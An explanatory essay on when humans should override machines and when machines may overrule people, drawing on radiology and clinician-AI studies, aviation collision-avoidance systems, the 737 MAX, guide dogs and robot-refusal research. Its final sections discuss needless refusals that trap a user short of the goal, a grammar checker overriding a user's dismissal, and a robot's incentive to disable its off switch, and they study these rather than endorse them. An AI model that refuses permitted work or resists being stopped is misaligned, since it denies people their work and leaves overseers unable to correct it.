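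The radiologists also treated the program's prediction as independent of their own opinion, although both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the program makes a prediction that is four times as common among people who have the disease as among people who don't. If the prediction is new evidence, the radiologist should move to 50%, but under the estimated weights the radiologist moves only to about 30%. If the program only reacted to a shadow that the radiologist had already taken into account, the estimate should stay at 20%, but the radiologist still moves to about 30%.

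This mistake can even push a radiologist the wrong way. Suppose the program usually predicts a 60% chance of disease for a shadow like this, but this time it predicts 30%. If the disease is rare, 30% looks like a warning, but it is low for a patient with such a shadow, so it is evidence against disease. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 22.5% of the assessments were of this kind, and the predictions made the radiologists less accurate on them.

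The program used only the X-ray, whereas the radiologists could also use the clinical history, and seeing it brought their estimates 4% closer to the specialists'. An ideal combination of the program's and a radiologist's information would have beaten 86% of the radiologists. Most of the radiologists would have done better by adopting the program's prediction, though the experiment measured changes in estimates and did not count overrides.

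Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a hospital should give some cases to the program and others to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, and should rarely combine the two. The right division depends on how good the program is. The program in their study dates from 2019, and one that could also read the clinical history might leave fewer cases for people. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, said in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). He and the physician Eric Topol argued for a similar separation of roles in a 2025 editorial.

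### Physicians with a language model

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both failures directly. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table covers the cases where the physician and CORA disagreed at first and one of them was right.

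| Who was right at first | Disputes | Physician ended with the right answer | Physician did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 171 | 110 | 61 |
| Physician | 48 | 31 | 17 |

The physicians adopted correct advice 64% of the time and resisted wrong advice 65% of the time, so they failed at about the same rate in both cases. But they lost 61 correct answers by rejecting correct advice and only 17 by adopting wrong advice, because CORA was right in most of the disputes.

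When physicians stuck to their own view in these disputes, they were right about one time in three (31 of 92). The ear doctors described earlier did about as well. The counts also imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have done better to accept all of its answers. But this was a written test with no patient to examine, so the physicians had no information about the case that CORA lacked.

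Physicians were much more willing to follow CORA when they thought a citation supported its answer. In those cases, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise, but they resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% otherwise. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The researchers didn't assign the citations at random, and a question may be harder when a source seems to support the wrong answer.

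*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used less tidy cases, drawn from real requests doctors had sent to specialists. In a randomised study, 101 American generalists wrote treatment plans with conventional resources, with GPT-5.4, or with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but physicians with AI still scored lower than many AI systems alone. They often left out useful actions the model had recommended. If they had included these actions, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' plans and the model's answers. The physicians therefore had something to contribute, even though both they and the model worked from written cases.

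Physicians who leave out an AI's recommendation haven't always overridden it. Some physicians never used the AI they were given, and those who did averaged only 1.8 exchanges with it. They may have overlooked good advice or never asked for it, and a hospital would have to fix those problems differently from distrust.

Physicians can also miss what the machine leaves out. Across the AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested, omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A physician who checks each recommendation carefully can still fail to notice that the machine never suggested an essential test.

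An earlier trial found almost no benefit from giving physicians a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 50 physicians had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggested that the physicians wrote poor prompts, clung to their first diagnosis or dismissed correct suggestions. They did not test these explanations, so the trial can't show how much of the gap between physicians using GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone was due to physicians wrongly overriding it.

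### Overrides in real work

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a large academic health system before and after it introduced a program that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists agreed with the program 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. They rejected about 30% of its flags in the first year, but only 12% by the second.

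The radiologists may have learned from experience that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. Either would produce the same fall. Death rates stayed about the same after the program arrived, but this is weak evidence about the overrides because the radiologists and the program disagreed on only about 3% of scans.

Second scans are the best available clue to who was right, but only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days. The published percentages imply that 26 of them were rescanned after a radiologist rejected the program's flag. On the second scan, the radiologist and the program both found no clot in 17 of these patients and both found a clot in eight. Another 48 patients were rescanned after only the radiologist had seen a clot. On the second scan, both found no clot in 26 and both found a clot in seven, while only the radiologist still saw one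 in the other 15.

The study can't show whether the radiologists' overrides, either rejecting a flag or diagnosing a clot by themselves, were right more often than wrong, because a clot can disappear with treatment between scans. Even among returning patients in whom both the radiologist and the program had found a clot the first time, both found one again in only 36%. The radiologists could also draw on the patient's history, which the program didn't analyse, but nobody measured how often that was their reason for overriding it.

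The software also recorded when a radiologist hovered over the image behind a flag. Radiologists who did this for about a quarter of the flags agreed with 91% of all their flags. Those who hardly ever looked and those who looked most often both agreed with about 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that those who hardly ever looked were ignoring the program, while those who looked most often were examining its evidence more critically. If so, two radiologists with the same override rate may be using their authority very differently.

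### Authority as a reason to investigate

People have less reason to gather information if they can't act on it, as in Aghion and Tirole's model of a firm. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model this problem in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. A principal, such as a hospital, gives the right to decide either to a machine, whose choices fit the hospital's aims better, or to a human, who can learn more about the options with effort. If the hospital needs that effort, it is more likely to leave the decision with the human. It may also spend less on making the machine reliable, or even adopt a machine that may be biased.

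It seems odd to want a worse machine. In an invented example, a doctor is right 95% of the time when she investigates a case, and accepts the machine's recommendation when she doesn't.

| Machine's accuracy | Cases the doctor investigates | Team's accuracy if the doctor decides |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% | 93% |
| 90% | 30% | 91.5% |
| 97% | None | 97% |

Improving the machine's accuracy from 85% to 90% makes the team worse, because the doctor investigates so much less. The team still does better than the machine alone at both levels, so the hospital should leave the decision with the doctor. Once the machine reaches 97%, the doctor's effort is no longer needed.

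Miller (2020) warns in an article for Stanford's business school that giving AI too much authority can unintentionally reduce human motivation. But authority isn't the only way to motivate people. A hospital could let the machine decide and reward doctors for reporting facts that change its recommendation.

Lack of effort also doesn't explain why radiologists combined the evidence badly in Agarwal's experiment. They spent about 4% longer on a case when they saw the program's prediction, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference to the results. But people may try harder in an experiment than they would after several years with the same software, so this doesn't refute the model.

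### Losing the skill to disagree

Even motivated doctors can override a machine sensibly only if they can still do the task themselves. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these patients in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

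If the doctors had come to rely on the software to point out growths, they may have searched less carefully without it. But the researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Only 19 doctors took part, all experienced, and three months is too short to tell whether the decline would last. The lower detection rate could also reflect reduced attention, which a doctor might recover quickly, rather than lost skill.

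If the effect is real, it weakens the case for relying on human overrides, because doctors who work with the software gradually lose the skill they need to overrule it. Giving the machine sole authority wouldn't solve this, since doctors would then practise even less. A hospital could instead have them handle some cases without the software and track their results. Agarwal's routing rule would provide some of this practice, because radiologists would decide certain cases without seeing the program's prediction.

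### Green's criticism

Many governments require a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that they assume people can recognise an algorithm's mistakes and correct them, when the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. The policies then do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look safe and let institutions blame the person overseeing it. Green proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works.

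The medical studies support part of this. In the two studies that allow a count, doctors who rejected the machine's advice were right only about a third of the time. But the physicians using CORA also resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 cases. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment had useful information and failed mainly at combining it with the program's. A defender of oversight could fairly call this a design problem that better procedures might solve. Green's demand for evidence would still apply, because somebody would have to show that those procedures work.

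### Procedures meant to help

There is only weak evidence that doctors make better decisions when they record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. This is a common proposal, meant to keep them from simply copying the machine. Everyone in the CORA study answered alone first, and they still gave up right answers. Some of Agarwal's radiologists read 50 patients' X-rays unaided before reading them again with the predictions, and their readings were part of the data that revealed the two mistakes. *From Tool to Teammate* tested an AI that compared its assessment with the clinician's and pointed out where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians did no better when they went first than when the AI did. The better reason to record a first judgement is that, without it, nobody can tell whether the doctor or the machine supplied the right answer.

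Hospitals could also require a reason for every override. This discourages careless rejections, but it also makes accepting the advice easier than rejecting it. The requirement might have helped the doctors using CORA, who more often erred by rejecting correct advice, but it would do harm with a machine that is often wrong. A more neutral rule would require a reason whenever the doctor and the machine first disagree, whichever answer the doctor then chooses.

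Having the machine explain its recommendations is less promising. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. It also cites Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors. CORA's citations had a similar drawback.

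A machine can show how uncertain its predictions are, ideally with calibrated probabilities. The radiologists in Agarwal's study saw probabilities, but uncertain predictions made their decisions worse. A machine can also convey uncertainty by listing several possible diagnoses. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians who saw such a list were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and physicians who saw a standard answer were 5 points more accurate. Either gain could be due to chance. When a prediction is very uncertain, it may be better for the doctor not to see it.

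Whichever of these procedures is used, someone still needs to check how the overrides turn out. In the health system with the clot-detecting program, the radiologist and the program disagreed on about 33 of every 1,000 scans. A panel of specialists could review all of these without knowing who had said what, using later tests where they exist. It should also review a random sample of the other 967, because those include any wrong advice that the radiologist accepted. Five years after the program arrived, some radiologists still rejected about half of its flags while others accepted nearly all of them. The panel's findings could show which radiologists were right.

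## When the machine may overrule the human

Aviation has given some machines priority over people because a pilot on a collision course has only seconds to decide, whereas a panel can review radiologists' overrides months later. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system whose instructions take priority over the air traffic controller's, and F-16 fighters have software that takes the controls to keep them from hitting the ground. The Boeing 737 MAX also had software that could move the controls by itself, and that software contributed to two crashes.

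### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo plane with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It first warns of nearby traffic and then, if the danger persists, issues a "resolution advisory", such as an order to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that the orders are complementary. The pilots must fly the manoeuvre themselves.

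The German accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | The pilot starts down, and TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew obeys within about two seconds |
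| 33 | The copilot points out the order to climb, and the captain replies, "He is guiding us down" | |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend | |
| 22 | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | All 71 people die |

The controller in Zurich was working alone while his colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision warning and the main telephone system, and he was also handling a delayed Airbus at another workstation. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but couldn't reach him by phone. The Zurich controller didn't know about the TCAS orders, because the system did not send them to the ground, and he missed the Boeing crew's report. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he turned back to the Airbus.

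The Tupolev crew knew about both the controller's order and the TCAS order, and had seen the other aircraft. They apparently didn't consider that the Boeing's TCAS was probably giving the opposite order to their own. They had taken a TCAS course but, unlike the Boeing's pilots, had never practised in a simulator. Their flight manual called the controller's instructions one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, but elsewhere prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS order.

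### Why either order would have worked

The controller's order came late, but it would still have prevented the collision if the Boeing had stayed level. Instead, both aircraft descended. When the Boeing's crew obeyed the TCAS order to descend faster, they reduced the height difference again. TCAS could reverse its orders only if the aircraft had swapped vertical positions by more than 100 feet, and these two were descending almost together.

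The table gives rough estimates of the vertical gap when the aircraft's paths crossed. The 1,100 feet is the height the Tupolev actually lost. The other two figures assume that a crew obeying TCAS reacts after five seconds and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute.

| | Boeing obeys TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev obeys the controller and descends | Collision | 1,100 feet |
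| Tupolev obeys TCAS and climbs | 1,550 feet | 775 feet |

If the Boeing stays level, the Tupolev does slightly better by obeying the controller, but if the Boeing descends, the Tupolev has to climb. Each crew's right choice depends on what the other will do, and they have no time to discuss it. They need a rule that both know beforehand, just as drivers need to know which side of the road to use.

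This makes the problem different from the disagreement over the man with chest pain, where a physician who overrules the robot doesn't change the best treatment for another doctor's patient. A pilot who ignores TCAS endangers a crew that is following it. The training objectives attached to *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), a letter from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, warn that ignoring an order restricts the other aircraft's choices, making its system less effective than if the disobedient aircraft had carried no TCAS.

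A rule that always put either TCAS or the controller first would have told the crews which instruction to follow. The case for TCAS is that it acts only when the normal means of keeping aircraft apart have failed, and it can coordinate both aircraft without anyone speaking. FlightGlobal adds that the controller's radar is slower to update and less accurate, especially when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

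### How the rules changed

ICAO's training guidance had recommended following TCAS over the controller since 1997. But its operating procedures also told pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict, and did not explain what to do if TCAS and the controller gave different orders. Conflicting orders and a manoeuvre against TCAS had already featured in a near-collision over Japan in January 2001, according to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003).

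In August 2002 ICAO urged governments to make clear that TCAS takes priority. Its *Procedures for Air Navigation Services*, changed in 2003, required pilots to follow a TCAS order even against the controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the order. The British version, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, also requires controllers to stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reports a TCAS order. The controller becomes responsible again for keeping that aircraft apart from affected traffic only when the crew reports returning to its earlier instructions or accepts new ones.

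Pilots may still disobey a TCAS order if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings about stalling, sudden wind changes or the ground take priority over TCAS. The 2003 procedures also kept the phrase about pilots' "full authority". This can be reconciled with the requirement to follow TCAS if pilots keep the power to disobey but have a duty not to use it without a specific safety reason. BFU accepted that pilots should in principle have the final decision, but argued that they have no better basis for it than TCAS.

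### A machine that takes the controls

A pilot who has fainted cannot act on an order. Hard turns can make fighter pilots faint or lose their sense of which way is up, and they can then fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 26% of US Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is meant to prevent them.

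According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, the system predicts the aircraft's path and combines its GPS position with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity, without the pilot having to do anything.

An automatic ground collision avoidance system waits until the last moment to take control because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. Earlier systems that only sounded a warning had to allow time for the pilot to react, so they often went off when there was no real danger. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines an activation as nuisance-free only if at least one control has to reach its permitted maximum before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground. If a gentler recovery would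 have worked, the system acted too early.

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense because pilots are likely to switch off a system that keeps interrupting them. But avoiding nuisance warnings means waiting longer to intervene, which leaves little room to recover if the map or the predicted path is wrong.

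The engineers also had to decide what a pilot could do during the recovery. Pilots insisted on final authority, so at first the test team let them override the system at any time by moving the controls. According to NLR, tests showed that a wrong input lasting 0.3 seconds could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of height. The team then locked out the pilot's roll and yaw inputs. Pilots could still pull up harder, within limits, or cancel the manoeuvre with a switch at the base of the control stick.

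A pilot in that design could therefore stop the recovery only by cancelling it deliberately and completely, and couldn't disrupt it by accident. This avoids the danger of blending human and machine commands, as some surgical robots do.

Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. If those recoveries were typical of real emergencies, the failure rate would probably be below about one in 550. But the test pilots were awake and expecting the manoeuvre, and real emergencies may involve conditions that nobody tested.

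Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, credits it with 12 saves since late 2014, involving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. In one, a student pilot in Arizona fainted during a hard manoeuvre, and the system levelled the wings and began pulling up while he regained consciousness. The count excludes accidents the system failed to prevent, but it is hard to doubt that the system prevented a crash in a case like this. The US Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in spring 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), which gives no newer total of saves.

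### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to make it handle more like the older aircraft. If a sensor beside the nose showed that the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

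The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610, which took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the sensor it was using read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and the captain used the electric switches on his control column to bring it back up. About five seconds after he released them, MCAS could act again, because the reading was still false. The crew countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

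Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' flight manual, assuming that a crew would treat any unwanted movement of the tail as a known fault and turn off the electric motor with two cutoff switches. A different crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely, with help from an extra pilot in the cockpit. But Flight 610's crew also faced false speed and height warnings, and MCAS moved the tail in separate bursts, which made the fault harder to recognise. Pulling back on the column stopped the electric motor in other circumstances, but not when MCAS was moving the tail.

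After the crash, Boeing and American regulators reminded crews about the cutoff switches. On 10 March 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them after a similar sensor failure. They then couldn't turn the manual wheel that moves the tail, because the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressed too hard on the tail. When the electric motor came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The engines had stayed near takeoff power, and investigators disagreed about how much the crew's handling contributed. But by then the pilots could recover only by following a difficult procedure correctly while a fault kept making the aircraft harder to control.

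The redesign that American regulators approved in November 2020 reduced MCAS's authority. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and doesn't act if they differ substantially. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can now always overcome its effect by pulling back on the column. The flight manual describes MCAS, and pilots train in a simulator for a failure.

### Conditions for giving the machine priority

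The three systems suggest six conditions for letting a machine overrule a person.

| Condition | TCAS in 2002 | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have too little time to decide | Yes | Yes | Not usually |
| The task is narrow and well tested | Yes | Yes | Narrow, but poorly tested for sensor failure |
| The sensing is independent | Yes, of the controller's radar | Yes, of the pilot's senses | No, one sensor could mislead it |
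| The action is limited | Yes, and pilots carry it out | Yes, one recovery | No, it could repeat |
| People know how to cancel it | Yes | Yes | The switches existed, but crews didn't know about MCAS |
| People know who has priority | No | Yes | No |

The first two conditions make the machine likely to decide better than the person, and independent sensing makes it less likely to share the person's errors. A single fault also must not easily mislead the machine, a condition that MCAS failed to meet.

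A machine that is wrong does less harm if its action is limited and people know how to cancel it. The limit has to apply to the total effect of repeated actions. A single MCAS command was fairly small, but repeated commands could move the stabilizer on the tail far enough to make the aircraft uncontrollable.

The Überlingen collision shows why people have to know whether the machine or the human has priority, even if the machine meets every other condition. TCAS gave the right instructions, but the Tupolev's captain thought he should obey the air traffic controller.

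Because this list comes from only three cases, they can't prove it is the right one. It is more useful for finding weaknesses in a new design, and a car that brakes by itself is a good test.

### Emergency braking and chest pain

Suppose a child runs into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour. With hard braking the car can stop in about 12 metres, but a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react will cover 21 metres before touching the brake. Only the machine can stop the car before it reaches the child, so automatic braking easily meets the condition about time.

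Automatic braking also has a narrow task and a record of success. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, has found that cars with automatic braking and collision warnings have about half as many front-to-rear crashes as cars without them. But a needless stop is more dangerous than a needless climb in an F-16, which usually takes the aircraft into empty sky. If a car brakes hard on a motorway because its camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the car behind may hit it. The system should therefore wait until a collision is almost certain, and should brake less hard or not at all when its sensors give conflicting readings.

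A way to cancel is harder to design. In many cars the driver can cancel automatic braking by pressing the accelerator. This is quick, but a startled driver may press it by mistake, which could do as much harm as the F-16 pilot's wrong input. A separate switch would prevent that mistake, but the driver wouldn't have time to find it. Designers could require a firm, sustained press, but the car would then brake for longer after a false alarm.

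Machine override is harder to justify for the man with chest pain. His physician has minutes, which may not be enough to settle the disagreement but is enough to refuse a drug. The robot may be relying on the same heart tracing as the physician. Most importantly, nobody can fully reverse a clot-dissolving drug, so a cancel button is no use once the pump has delivered it.

The presumption in favour of a robot with a better record still holds, because a hospital can treat the robot as airlines treat TCAS and leave it to the physician to give the drug. The hospital would need a much stronger case to let the robot inject the drug over a physician's objection.

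An implanted defibrillator comes closer to meeting the conditions for taking control. It shocks the heart when it detects a deadly rhythm, and the patient may be unconscious before anyone else can help. Its task is narrow, and doctors can suspend the shocks from most models by placing a magnet over the device. It still gives some patients painful shocks they don't need, so even a device well suited to acting on its own needs careful testing and adjustment.

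### Limits that pilots can't override

Auto GCAS lets the pilot cancel, but some aircraft have limits that the pilot can't exceed with the normal controls. In ordinary operation, an Airbus with electronic flight controls prevents the pilot from banking too steeply, stalling or pulling hard enough to overstress the aircraft. Boeing chose softer limits for its 777. The controls resist such inputs, but the pilot can exceed the limits by pushing or pulling hard enough.

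Engineers who favour hard limits argue that the limits let pilots react faster. A pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back without worrying about stalling. A frightened or disoriented pilot also can't make the emergency worse by exceeding the limits. The Auto GCAS tests support this argument because they showed that even a brief wrong input could ruin a recovery.

Pilots who oppose hard limits reply that designers can't foresee every emergency. They often cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered with a pull of around five times the force of gravity, about twice the design limit for such aircraft. The pull damaged the aircraft, but everyone survived. A hard limit on that force might have prevented the recovery, although limits on banking might also have prevented the dive.

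The other danger is that the machine enforces the limit at the wrong time. In November 2014, two of the three angle sensors on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze in similar positions. The computers used the two readings that agreed and rejected the third, which was right. As the aircraft's speed changed, the false readings made it appear close to stalling, so the computers pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the captain stopped the descent by holding the stick back.

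Comparing sensors protects against a single fault, but not against several sensors failing in the same way. The Airbus designers had a good reason to stop pilots from stalling the aircraft, but pilots also needed a way to turn that protection off when it responded to a stall that wasn't happening. The Lufthansa crew regained normal handling after speaking to engineers on the ground and switching off one of the computers that supplied the false readings. Airbus then gave crews a procedure for doing this themselves.

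Pilots' attitudes to automatic control can also change with experience. Mark Skoog, who managed the ground-avoidance project at NASA, recalls in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* that fighter pilots once resisted the technology. They came to accept it partly because tests showed that it rarely interfered and that it recovered the aircraft much as they would have. This is a reason to keep a deliberate way for pilots to cancel a recovery, even if they should hardly ever use it. They can then learn to trust the machine without assuming that its designers thought of everything.

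## When a robot should refuse an instruction

A robot that refuses an order takes away much less of the human's authority than one that takes over. A machine that takes the controls from a pilot replaces the pilot's decision with its own, but if a hospital robot refuses to start a drug pump, the physician can still inject the drug by hand.

That freedom depends on there being another way to act. If the robot's pump is the only way to give the drug, its refusal amounts to a veto. If the robot instead refuses the physician's order to stop and keeps the pump running, it is overriding the physician.

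### Guide dogs

At a kerb, a blind person with a guide dog listens to the traffic and says "forward" when it is moving parallel to the crossing. The Seeing Eye's *Seeing Eye Dogs* explains that the dog watches for cars that turn into the crossing or run the light, and disobeys until it is safe to go. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. They teach it only after the dog has mastered the basics, according to the Israel Guide Dog Center's *What Is Intelligent Disobedience?* (2025). In one exercise, a silent electric scooter passes just as the handler says "forward", and the trainers praise the dog for waiting.

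A guide dog can be right to refuse an instruction without being the better decision-maker overall. The handler chooses the destination and, under the rules in Pilot Dogs' *Traffic Awareness and Safety* (2023), is responsible for judging when it is safe to enter the street. The dog is responsible for evading moving cars, which it can see and the handler can't.

Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, propose building a robot that could do the same job, partly because only about 2% of blind people in the US work with guide dogs. They break intelligent disobedience into five steps:

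1. The robot has standing aims, such as keeping the handler safe.
2. It works out what the handler wants now, usually to reach some place.
3. It works out how the handler plans to get there.
4. It checks whether the order conflicts with the standing aims.
5. If so, it looks for a way round the conflict, such as waiting or leading the handler to another crossing.

The third step could make a robot more useful than a guide dog. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes a handler who orders a turn that is safe but leads towards a crossing the handler can't safely manage. A robot that recognises the plan can suggest another route before they reach the crossing. If the robot has guessed the destination wrongly, the handler only has to say so.

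Mirsky and Stone also want the robot to be able to use reasonable force to stop the handler, which goes beyond refusal. Mirsky's later paper separates refusal from force by level of autonomy. A dog that won't cross is at level 2, and one that pulls its handler away from an obstacle is at level 3, because it briefly controls where both of them go. But the paper calls both "intelligent disobedience", along with a grammar checker that corrects a legal document after the user has dismissed the correction. The grammar checker is much harder to defend than the dog, because nobody is in danger, the user has already considered the change, and the "error" may be a legal term.

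Mirsky suggests starting with robots that share their users' aims and have clearly defined limits, and says that human designers should keep ultimate control. This protects the public from a robot that sets its own rules, but it doesn't give the handler any control. The designers decide when the robot will refuse, and the handler may not learn what they decided until the robot refuses an instruction at the kerb.

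### Needless refusals

*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide dog's situation as a mathematical game. On each turn the human proposes an action, and the robot obeys or disobeys. If it disobeys, nothing changes. The human can recognise the actions that lead to the goal, but only the robot can tell which of the others are harmful. The robot gains a point for refusing a harmful action and loses one for refusing a harmless one.

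If a safe route exists, the human and robot reach the goal when both play as well as possible, even though the robot gets no points for arriving. Otherwise they are in what Hornig and Mirsky call a "safety trap", where the robot keeps preventing harm but the human never gets anywhere. The scoring rewards the robot for staying in the trap, because it earns another point each time it refuses a harmful order. Hornig and Mirsky argue that the human can avoid the trap by insisting on actions that lead to the goal, since the robot loses points by refusing those.

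The human in the game can't act without the robot, so the robot's refusals are vetoes, but a real handler can let go of the harness. The game also assumes that the robot always knows which actions are harmful and that the surroundings don't change. Neither is true on a busy road.

Suppose a handler gives a robot 1,000 orders to cross a road, 20 of them dangerous, and the robot refuses 95% of the dangerous orders and 5% of the safe ones. It makes 19 necessary refusals and 49 needless ones. The needless refusals are still worth accepting, because waiting at a kerb is far better than being hit by a car. But a handler who finds that most refusals are needless may start to ignore them. And in a hospital, waiting can be more dangerous than acting.

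### Five grounds for refusal

Danger is only one reason to refuse. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions that an order must meet before a robot accepts it. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

| Condition | What the robot checks | Example of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether it knows how to do the task | It has no procedure for preparing this drug |
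| Capacity | Whether it is physically able to | Its pump is broken |
| Priority and timing | Whether it can do the task now | It is treating a more urgent patient |
| Social role | Whether it has to obey this person | A visitor gave the order |
| Permissibility | Whether the task would break a rule | The patient is allergic to the drug |

A robot that refuses for lack of knowledge, capacity or time isn't challenging anyone's right to decide, because it can't do what the person wants, or can't do it yet. A robot that refuses because of the person's social role is disputing their right to give the order. The robot can refuse an order that it could carry out, from someone entitled to give it, only on the grounds that the action is impermissible.

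Briggs and Scheutz programmed part of this into a small humanoid robot. The robot adopts a goal if the person requesting it has a role that obliges the robot to obey, unless a rule permits the robot to refuse. The only such rule in the demonstration covers actions that might harm a person or the robot itself.

A person told a robot standing near an edge to walk forward. The robot's sonar detected no surface ahead, so it refused and explained why. When the person repeated the order, the robot objected that walking forward was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the order again, and the robot walked forward.

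By giving its reason instead of just saying "I can't", the robot let the person know what would change its answer. But it accepted the person's promise to catch it without checking that they could. That may be good enough when only the robot would fall, but a robot shouldn't give a patient a drug they're allergic to just because somebody promises to deal with the reaction.

The safety rule would also need to change before a hospital could use it. Any operation might harm the patient, so a surgical robot that could refuse any action that might cause harm could refuse every operation. It would have to compare the risk of obeying with the risk of refusing, which is much harder than detecting an edge. Briggs and Scheutz present their robot only as a proof of concept, and they wrote its explanations by hand.

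### Why a robot should let people stop it

An order to stop deserves separate treatment, because a robot that refuses it leaves the human with no say. A robot that pursues a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, since it can't reach the goal once it's switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how the robot's uncertainty about the goal can remove that reason.

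In one model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human allow or stop it. Switching off is worth 0, so a rational human allows the action if it is worth more than 0 and stops it otherwise.

In an invented example, a robot is about to give a drug. By its own estimate, the drug is worth +10 to the patient with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the expected value is

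0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the robot waits for a physician who is never wrong, the patient gets the drug only when it helps, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does better by waiting, even though it estimates that the drug will probably help.

Now suppose that the physician makes the wrong choice at rate *e*, whether the drug is good or bad. The expected value of waiting is

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

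Waiting is better than acting while this value is more than 2, so the robot should defer to the physician unless the physician is wrong in more than 40% of such cases.

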